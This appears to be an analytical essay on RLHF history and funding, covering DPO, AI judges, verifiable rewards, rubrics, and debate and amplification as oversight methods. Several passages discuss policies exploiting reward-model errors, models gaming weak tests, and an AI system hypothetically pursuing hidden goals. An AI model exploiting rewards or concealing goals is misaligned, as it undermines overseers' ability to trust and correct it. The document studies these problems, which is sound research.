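The size of the market for labelers' work is easier to judge from the companies that sell it than from those that buy it. Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, according to documents that Weinberg and Huang describe in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*. Its rival Surge AI took in more than $1 billion that year, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters. Surge had no outside investors, so its customers paid for its growth. Meta later struck a $14.3 billion deal that valued Scale at almost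 $29 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Those two companies' revenues add up to about $1.9 billion, but not all of that paid for comparisons. Fast Company Middle East reports that training firms also supply prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, and that some help other businesses adapt AI to their needs. Estimates of the whole market are less reliable. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, puts AI laboratories' spending at more than $10 billion a year, but calls this a rough guess by investors and insiders. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend a combined $1 billion or so in 2025 on experts and simulated training environments. None of these figures shows how much developers spend on preference data alone.

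Some of the money bought expertise. ForkLog cites the data company Labelbox, which says about a fifth of its contractors earn more than $90 an hour, six times the wage assumed in the cost estimate for the 2020 summaries. Useful experts are also getting harder to find. In Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, one expert recalls finding three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do, but he found it harder to come up with any for GPT-5.

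### The same method on a larger scale

Between 2020 and 2023 the number of comparisons in a large project rose more than twentyfold.

| | OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Meta's Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 64,832 | About 162,000 | 1,418,091 |
| Largest reward model, in parameters | 6.7 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Collection | In batches | Weekly model updates in the last five weeks | Weekly batches |

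Anthropic's project was still fairly small, with roughly 20 crowdworkers providing about 80% of the data. Meta's was much larger, and its comparisons were longer, averaging about four turns of conversation. Meta's labelers wrote the prompts themselves.

Meta's researchers had first paid for example answers, but they stopped at 27,540 after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the labelers'. They decided that comparisons were a better use of labelers' time. They alternated between labeling and training, as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017. They also kept the KL penalty and the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores, but added a term that pushed the scores further apart when labelers strongly preferred one answer.

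The spending let Meta catch up quickly. Eight months after ChatGPT's release, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts and called a tie on another 31.5%. The prompts did not include coding or reasoning, so the comparison shows only that the two models were about equal at ordinary conversation.

Meta's reward models were still improving with more comparisons when the project ended. Even so, the helpfulness model predicted labelers' choices only 63% of the time on Meta's own test set. It was right 81% of the time when labelers thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference. Paying for more comparisons couldn't make people agree about answers of similar quality.

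Company researchers also changed the method. Glaese and colleagues divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice, and asked people to try to make the chatbot Sparrow break one rule at a time. They trained a separate reward model to detect violations. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow also showed labelers its evidence, so they could check a factual answer without doing their own research. Labelers judged its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

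Bai and colleagues found a way to detect over-optimisation without a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two models to train the policy. Both models scored the policy similarly until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's particular errors. The test can't detect a mistake that labelers made in both halves.

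Larger base models also seem to have reduced the alignment tax. At Anthropic, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the prompt had no worked examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. But the score on quantitative GRE questions rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, and the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The steady average supports Lambert's view that ability comes mainly from the base model.

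### Preference training without a reward model

The best-known simplification of RLHF came from Stanford University. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. None of its six authors had worked on OpenAI's 2017 or 2019 papers.

Their method, DPO, rearranges the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that it expresses the reward r in terms of the policy π and the starting model ρ:

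r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

β again sets the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every response the model could write, which is impractical. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt share it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels out.

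If a labeler preferred response A to response B, the loss is therefore

−log σ(β log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model. Both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes A 148 times as likely as before and B 148 times less likely. The logarithms are now 5 and −5, the gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the predicted chance is 73%. The loss falls to 0.31, exactly as it would for a reward model that gave A one point more than B.

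DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities provide the scores. Training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When the researchers tried a simpler version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These results didn't show that DPO would work as well on much larger models. The tests also used fixed sets of comparisons, so labelers couldn't correct new faults as the policy changed. Christiano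 and colleagues had found such corrections important in Pong. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how over-optimisation would affect DPO.

The DPO team had ordinary academic funding, including a university seed grant, a fellowship and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. A Stanford centre provided some of the computing. The team didn't have to pay for the expensive parts, because it used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published and base models that anyone could download. DPO is good evidence that a major improvement in preference training did not require a commercial laboratory's budget, but weaker evidence that such work needs little money in total, since the companies had already paid for the data.

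### Models in place of labelers

Another way to save money was to have an AI model make the comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which appeared shortly after ChatGPT, did this to train models to be harmless. People write down principles, a model picks whichever of two responses fits them better, and these choices train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. In an earlier Anthropic project, crowdworkers had made about 44,000 comparisons of harmful responses, some of which were upsetting to read, so AI feedback also spared people unpleasant work.

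By a rough calculation, AI comparisons could be far cheaper than human ones. Each human comparison in the 2020 summaries project cost at least 46 cents, assuming 2,000 hours of labeling at $15 an hour. A model with 52 billion parameters needs about 83 trillion operations to read an 800-token comparison. On a processor that rents for $3 an hour and performs 100 trillion operations a second, the reading costs less than a tenth of a cent. If the model also wrote out its reasoning and used ten times as much computing, the comparison would still cost less than a cent. These figures exclude the cost of building the AI judge.

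The savings are worth less if the judge is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but which method it preferred depended on the instructions. When they asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it preferred DPO 54% of the time, closer to the human figure of 58%. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

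Meta's results suggest a similar risk. With GPT-4 as the judge, Meta's final chat model was preferred to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, while human evaluators rated the two about equal. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap. AI feedback makes checking preferences much faster and cheaper, but it adds the judge's biases to whatever the judge has learned from people.

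### Answers that a program can check

Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained broken web addresses. A program can test an address almost instantly, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the address looks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this kind of check to whole tasks. A program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the result becomes the reward.

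According to Lambert, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI introduced RLVR to instruction-following models with Tülu 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, credits R1's success with making the approach popular. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering through rewards for following simple rules, such as using the required format.

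DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, training makes the two correct answers more likely in proportion to 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely in proportion to 0.25. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

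RLVR is close to the ordinary reinforcement learning that Christiano and colleagues wanted to go beyond in 2017, because both require someone to write down what counts as success. It avoids many of the problems with human approval, since an answer can't earn a reward by flattering anyone. But a model can still exploit a weak test, and a reliable reward doesn't guarantee that researchers understand why training works. *Sailing by the Stars* cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases researchers could quickly see that scores had risen, but the rise was not evidence that the model had learned from correct answers.

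### Did money follow verifiability?

Developers soon began spending heavily on tasks that a program can check. Many of these take place in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulations where a model can practise, such as copies of real apps. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* reports that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them. Surge and another large data company, Mercor, were also investing in environments because their customers wanted fewer fixed datasets and more simulations.

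R1 showed that the method worked before this surge of interest, which suggests that money followed verifiability. But checkable tasks are often valuable for other reasons. Companies will pay for a model that writes working code or operates business software, and might have invested in those skills even if progress were harder to measure. Better base models may also have made reinforcement learning more productive. Developers also continued to use human judgement, since OpenAI's planned $1 billion for 2025 covered experts as well as environments.

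Money also pays for verifiability. An environment is useful only after someone has built the simulated app, invented tasks and worked out how to check whether the model has completed them. This work is expensive, and it makes checking faster. The shift to RLVR therefore supports the idea that quick checks attract investment, but it is poor evidence that they produce fast progress without investment.

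### Written criteria for answers without a key

Most requests have no single correct answer that a program can look up. Developers can extend the approach to some of these requests with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A model checks the response against each criterion, and the share of criteria met, or a weighted total, becomes the reward. Lambert's 2026 textbook classifies rubrics as a kind of AI feedback. Training firms now sell rubrics, which lets experts contribute without comparing every pair of answers.

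An example from Bai and colleagues shows what a rubric could add. Someone asks how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation but wrongly states that a candidate needs at least 250 of 270 electors. Anthropic's reward models scored the fluent answer much higher, although the company's researchers had written it to be the worse one. A rubric could include the criterion "states that a candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes", and a judge checking for this would mark the answer down.

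Sparrow's 23 rules were an earlier version of the same idea, but they applied to every conversation, and people judged whether the model had broken them. Glaese and colleagues found that asking people about one rule at a time produced more targeted judgements than asking whether a conversation was good overall. They also found that following the rules better could make some kinds of bias worse, because the rules covered individual responses rather than patterns across many responses.

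Rubrics have the same limitation. They make fuzzy tasks more like crisp ones, because a criterion is quick to check once someone has written it, but a model can meet every criterion and still give a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. People still have to choose the criteria, and for an essay or a piece of advice, that may be as hard as judging the answer.

### Human preferences in late 2026

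As of September 2026, Lambert calls RLHF just one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. Preference training, which includes RLHF and DPO, shapes a model's style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

Learning from human preferences is still important. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A model could bluntly tell them to practise and get some sleep, or it could first acknowledge the stress and then suggest one quick rehearsal. Both answers contain sensible advice, but no program can determine which one the person would rather read.

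Lambert also reports that many papers published after ChatGPT's release claimed to approximate RLHF with a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning, but that later research repeatedly found preference training hard to do without. This is some evidence against Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have worked about as well with supervised training.

It is harder to say how much human preferences contribute to any particular model. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers called reward models central to performance but published very little about how they trained or tested them. Meta was unusually open in giving the number of comparisons behind Llama 2. In 2026 Lambert still described leading research as often hidden inside large technology companies. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how many comparisons went into a leading commercial model, or how many of them came from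 people.

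## Was progress fast before the money, and what else could explain it?

RLHF was six years old when Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. The argument from RLHF holds only if the method advanced fast before that kind of commercial spending began, and if quick checks are the only good explanation for that speed. Both are hard to establish, because "fast" can mean several things and because the language models that the researchers started from were improving over the same years.

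### Six milestones in 65 months

| Milestone | Months since the last | Base model | Comparisons | Main check | Commercial money by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated robots, June 2017 | – | None | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Hidden true score | Google's share of the team's budget |
| Games with demonstrations, November 2018 | 17 | None | Up to 6,800, mostly from a program | Hidden true score | Google's share of the budget |
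| Style and first summaries, September 2019 | 10 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 5,000 for style, 60,000 per set of summaries | Labelers' win rate | Investment in OpenAI, too late to pay for much |
| Better summaries, September 2020 | 12 | GPT-3 type, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 | Win rate, plus labelers' agreement with researchers | Investment in base models; customers for three months |
| InstructGPT becomes the default, January 2022 | 16 | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | Win rate, including with new labelers | Investment and customers |
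| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 10 | GPT-3.5 | Unpublished | Trainers' rankings, then users' reports | Investment and customers; competitors followed |

Each date marks a publication or release, so the work began earlier. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

### Three measures of speed

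Investors' money could hardly have helped before the middle of 2019, and whether progress sped up afterward depends on whether the table includes the 2018 row. With that row, the two steps up to September 2019 took 27 months, an average of 13.5 each, and the next three took 38 months, an average of just under 13. By this count, commercial money barely changed the pace. But scores on the games that both Atari papers used show no clear general progress between 2017 and 2018. Without the 2018 row, the first step took 27 months and the later ones about 13 each, so RLHF seems to have progressed about twice as fast once investors arrived.

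The early years look better when judged by the difficulty of the tasks. In June 2017 the method could teach a simulated robot to do backflips. By September 2020 labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those by the posts' own writers. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers gave the larger model's summaries seven out of seven 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written ones. A group of about eight or nine authors took the method from backflips to these summaries in 39 months.

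Adoption gives the opposite picture, with slow progress for about five years and then very fast progress. RLHF reached no OpenAI product before 2021, and most of the industry ignored it until ChatGPT. But adoption is a poor guide to research progress, because companies take up a method when they have something to sell, so the measure partly reflects the money whose influence it is supposed to test.

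The difficulty of the tasks is the measure closest to the premise, which is about research rather than sales or publication dates. Whether progress was fast before the money then depends on when the early period ends. If it ends in September 2020, RLHF advanced fast by almost any standard, but investors were already paying for base models. Ending it in mid-2019 excludes most of the commercial money, but also the best results. By then the team could make GPT-2 write in a chosen style and had a summariser that mostly copied sentences. That was still a large advance on teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, and probably faster progress than most alignment research made at the time, but it was more modest than the usual story suggests.

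### A schedule that slipped

Christiano's account contains the best evidence against fast early progress. He writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the first project was "surprisingly successful" and he then planned to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018. The mid-2017 prototype had to use an LSTM because the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, was not yet available.

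He also planned a first prototype of amplification, his method for supervising harder tasks, for around the end of 2018. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. The first schedule ran 12 months, from June 2017 to the middle of 2018, and 2.5 times that is 30 months. The first paper on language models came out after 27 months. The second schedule ran 18 months, from June 2017 to the end of 2018, and 2.5 times that is 45 months, or until the spring of 2021.

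If ease of checking set the pace of research, amplification should have slipped further than RLHF, because its results are harder to check. Christiano estimated that both slipped by the same factor, which does not support that explanation. But this is a single rough estimate, recalled years later, and it concerns first prototypes, which may be easy to check even when the finished method is not.

A project can finish late and still have moved fast if its plan was unrealistic. Rahtz's attempt to rebuild the 2017 system took 2.7 times as long as he expected. Delays of this size may be normal in deep reinforcement learning.

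The failed prototype is more informative than the missed dates because it shows that finding out early that an approach is bad is useful only if a better one is available. Christiano and Radford could tell fairly quickly that the LSTM was not good enough, so they didn't spend a year on a larger one. But they still needed a better language model to build a working system, and the next RLHF paper on language appeared more than two years later.

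### Models too weak to learn from feedback

The delay suggests a third explanation besides checking and funding, that RLHF advanced when base models became strong enough for it. Amodei says something close to this in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. He says RLHF was "the whole reason" for scaling up language models at OpenAI, because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

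People often repeat the remark without the next part of the recording, where another co-founder adds that the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, which would help persuade people to take safety seriously. Amodei agrees, so "the whole reason" is too strong even by his own account. Anthropic also sells large models and presents itself as a safety company, so its founders have a motive to remember scaling as safety work.

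A 2019 interview makes hindsight a less likely explanation. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed Amodei that year for what became a book about OpenAI, and *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes the book at length. Amodei told her that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. By Hao's account, GPT-1 was too limited for this, so he worked with Radford, and safety researchers helped train the larger models that led to GPT-2. Hao also reports that Amodei later saw scaling language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He had more than one reason to want bigger models, but he was already giving RLHF as one of them in 2019.

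Larger models did make RLHF work better. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested them on news summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another, which was 66.9%.

However, model size cannot explain the whole improvement. The smaller of the two 2020 models also beat the human-written summaries, and it was only 1.7 times as large as the 2019 model that copied its sources. Either the newer model was much better for its size, perhaps because it had learned from more or better text, or the other changes caused most of the improvement. Those changes included closer supervision of the labelers, which made their checks of the summaries more reliable.

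### Money that arrived through the model

If RLHF had to wait for strong models, which are expensive, then money could still be the underlying cause. Hao describes how the scale of computing changed when Microsoft invested. Before then, researchers called a model large if it had trained on a few dozen chips, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford felt lucky to have ten. Microsoft was about to deliver a machine with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. The result was GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT.

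Research also helped bring in money. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last important holdout against Microsoft's investment, and neither the robot hand nor the Dota players impressed him. He wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2 that could do some basic summarising, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Safety researchers had helped build GPT-2 partly so that people could train it with feedback, and it then helped attract the investment that paid for its successor.

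The RLHF results up to 2020 perhaps didn't depend much on what the investment bought. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI built before Microsoft invested, had 1.5 billion parameters, and the smaller summariser of 2020 had 1.3 billion. The computing needed to train a base model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on, so if the small model was trained on as much text as GPT-3, it needed about 0.7% of GPT-3's computing. A laboratory funded by donations could probably have afforded that.

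In practice the team didn't have to train its base models itself. It thanked Brown and three other colleagues, who had all worked on GPT-3, for training and evaluating them. Investors' money made strong models easier to get, but the main result of 2020 did not depend on a model that only investors could afford.

InstructGPT is a harder case because its smallest version, though no larger, learned from a bigger reward model and from prompts that paying customers had written. By 2022 a cheap model could give an impressive result, but the project that produced it relied on a business.

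### Debate and amplification

At OpenAI in 2018, some of the researchers behind RLHF also worked on two ideas whose results are much harder to check. This is the closest thing to an experiment comparing a team that had quick checks with one that did not, which no one ran.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a person could judge questions they couldn't answer alone. Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris described amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and the person combines the answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and can help the person with even harder questions.

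Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers and the RLHF papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020. They had the same employer and, in 2018, the same donors. The comparison therefore holds talent and money roughly constant, although the number of people working on each idea may have differed.

A labeler can read a post and its summaries in a couple of minutes and say which summary is better. With debate, researchers want to know whether the judge reached the right answer to a question that is too hard for the judge to check. The win rate doesn't measure this, because a debater who is good at misleading people will also win. The 2018 papers avoided the problem by using toy tasks. In the debate paper, two agents argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge saw only a few of the pixels. The amplification paper used puzzles with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path through a network.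 As with the Atari scores, the true answers were hidden, but researchers could check them at once. These tasks couldn't show researchers whether success on a digit or a puzzle would carry over to a business plan.

RLHF faced a similar gap between games and language in 2017. Researchers could close it because labelers can judge ordinary text fairly well. Debate and amplification are meant for tasks beyond what labelers can judge, so when researchers move to realistic tasks, they can no longer rely on labelers to check the results.

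Before Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, his team began work on what *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* calls "simple settings where humans needed to use AI systems to solve subtasks". This led to a 2021 paper on summarising books. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Someone judging a later stage could read the earlier summaries instead of the book, so each judgement took little time. But checking whether the final summary was faithful meant reading the book. The team was using much the same method as before, but a full check now took hours or days instead of minutes.

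So far the comparison favours the checking explanation. Christiano gives another reason why these ideas lagged. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working "interestingly" with models the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters. He says he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Taken literally, that means about 670 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of the full GPT-3. By his account, there was no model that could have shown his ideas working while he was at OpenAI.

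Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF did not do well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. One reason for developing RLHF early was to get started on that work. Since the follow-up had to wait anyway, he concludes that researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on problems that suit small models. He calls this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

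### Where debate stands in 2026

Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, so if weak models were the only obstacle, debate and amplification should have worked well by now. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear whether either method would work for research tasks that people are bad at judging. Neither of the two reasons they give is that models are too weak.

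Splitting up a hard judgement can leave pieces that are also hard to judge. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and part of the evidence is an experiment on another model that researchers made misbehave on purpose. Someone has to decide how much that experiment reveals about the new system. Experts may disagree, and if they get this one piece wrong, the whole assessment can fail. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

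The other reason is that the pieces are hard to put back together. Debate breaks a claim into deductive steps that one can check in turn, but evidence about safety is probabilistic, and its errors are often correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is at least 20%. There is currently no satisfactory way to tell which case applies.

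Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot, with the non-expert acting as overseer and the expert supplying the answer key. They also suggest using research problems that people have already solved but that the AI system has not seen. Both tests are meant to give researchers studying debate a true answer that is hidden from the system, as the Atari score did for RLHF.

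### Why both explanations fit

| Work | Could researchers check it quickly? | Were the models strong enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on an LSTM, 2017 | Yes | No | Not worth scaling up |
| RLHF for summaries, 2020 | Yes | Yes | People preferred its summaries to human-written ones |
| Debate and amplification, 2018–2020 | Only on toy tasks | No, according to Christiano | Little success on realistic tasks |
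| Debate and amplification, 2026 | Only where someone knows the answer | Probably | Unclear for hard research tasks |

The summaries of 2020 had both quick checks and strong models, while debate and amplification had neither at the time, so comparing them cannot show which advantage made the difference. The LSTM prototype is more useful because it was quick to check but led to no further progress, which shows that quick checks alone were not enough for fast progress.

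The state of debate in 2026 suggests that strong models are not enough either. This evidence is weaker, because debate is now expected to establish that a powerful AI system is safe, which no one expected of RLHF in 2020. Debate may well work on easier tasks. By early 2023, Christiano thought that some of the follow-up work had begun to succeed.

The two causes also overlap. If debate fails with a weak model, researchers can't tell whether the idea is bad or the model argues badly. A stronger model makes the experiment more informative, so some of the apparent effect of model strength comes from better checking. Money also contributes, because it pays for the stronger model. A defender of the checking explanation can accept this, but then has to give up the claim that better tests alone can speed up alignment research.

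### One case, chosen because it succeeded

People discuss the history of RLHF because it worked. They would not write a retrospective on a project that was just as easy to check but failed, so looking only at famous methods makes quick checks seem more effective than they are.

RLHF's success alone is weak evidence that quick checks help alignment projects succeed. Suppose that half of all alignment projects are quick to check. If quick checks make no difference, half of the successful projects will be quick to check. If they double a project's chance of success, two thirds will be. Someone who considers these two possibilities equally likely, and then learns that one successful project was quick to check, should raise their confidence in the second from 50% to 57%. Details of the history, such as how the team found and fixed the copying problem, can add to this evidence.

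At least one OpenAI project is evidence to the contrary. Anyone can see whether a robot hand has solved a Rubik's Cube, and the robotics team had the same donors as the safety team. Yet Hao describes the team's progress as slow and costly because the hardware kept causing trouble. The team eventually produced a demonstration that the press admired. Each test needed a working physical machine, so checking was slower than it seems, but the example still shows that being able to recognise success does not make it easier to achieve.

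RLHF may also have been an unusually easy problem once the models were good enough. Christiano and colleagues described their paper as part of a recent trend of scaling up ways to learn rewards, alongside systems that imitated people or inferred their goals from demonstrations. The components were ready, and much of the remaining work was making them run together at a larger scale. Such a method can advance quickly for a few years even if it isn't typical of the field.

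### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano writes in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thinks the team did it before it mattered commercially, and that someone else would have done it once it did. In a footnote, he makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

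Research outside OpenAI supports him up to a point. Böhm's group published its learned reward for summaries in the same month as OpenAI's first attempt, and Kreutzer's groups had already used human ratings to improve translation. Ziegler and colleagues list several others, including Yi and colleagues, who had learned rewards from people to improve a dialogue system but then used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues had trained dialogue models on signs of people's preferences in conversation, and OpenAI's team followed their work in using the KL penalty, an essential part of the method. None of these groups trained a model as large as GPT-2 in this way, so their work shows that others were pursuing the idea, but not that anyone else was about to build InstructGPT.

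*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that any company with the first successful chatbot would have had to train away much of its bad behaviour, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. But it denies that another company would soon have built models on the scale of GPT-3. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Hao concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling before then. The author admits that the essay is not a balanced analysis, and its argument depends on scaling having been avoidable. If the essay is right, though, the base model was the scarce part, and RLHF would have followed from it.

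However, Hao reports that after Irving moved to DeepMind in late 2019, he circulated a memo arguing for scaling up language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. The idea spread partly through the same people, so DeepMind's later work is not good evidence of what would have happened without them. Habryka objected to counting Anthropic for the same reason.

If others would have developed RLHF when it became profitable, then commercial money could have produced it without a safety team. This somewhat supports the funding explanation, because it means that money would have been sufficient. It does little to weaken the checking explanation, because the question there is whether money was necessary, and the team developed the method early with little of it. But it does weaken the idea that RLHF shows how alignment research in general could move faster, because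 companies would have had no similar reason to develop a method whose benefits nobody could see.

Christiano adds that a later start might have led to a different method. As models improve, they may predict people's judgements well enough that developers no longer need to collect many new comparisons. He says he and others discussed this possibility at the time. Anthropic's use of AI feedback in 2022 was a step in that direction.

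### Measurable targets and plenty of money

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) is a more recent case of alignment research with a score to improve. It describes an Anthropic experiment with AI agents and ten benchmarks of alignment failure.

Anthropic's work closely resembles the Atari experiments, because in both cases someone could try an idea, look at a number and move on. But Anthropic also had ample funds and very strong models, so all three explanations predict rapid progress. The RLHF work of 2017 to 2019 is still the better test because its models were weak and investors had contributed little.

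The new study suggests that the effect of money may be changing. In 2017 Brockman thought more dollars would not make OpenAI move faster, and in 2023 Aschenbrenner reported that it could not find enough good alignment researchers to hire. A company that can use AI agents as researchers can buy more research effort by paying for more computing. This is easiest where a benchmark sorts good ideas from bad ones without a person reading each result. Quick checks would then matter more than before, because they would determine where extra money has any effect.

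The benchmarks still have to measure the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues note that people currently design the measures that such agents try to improve, including "performance gap recovered", which measures how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker supervisor trains it. They expect agents to design the measures eventually, with flaws that people will find harder to spot, and every later study that uses a flawed measure will inherit the flaw. The copying summariser of 2019 misled one small team for one project, and the team discovered the fault by reading the summaries. Thousands of automated experiments could repeat a similar mistake before anyone reads their results.
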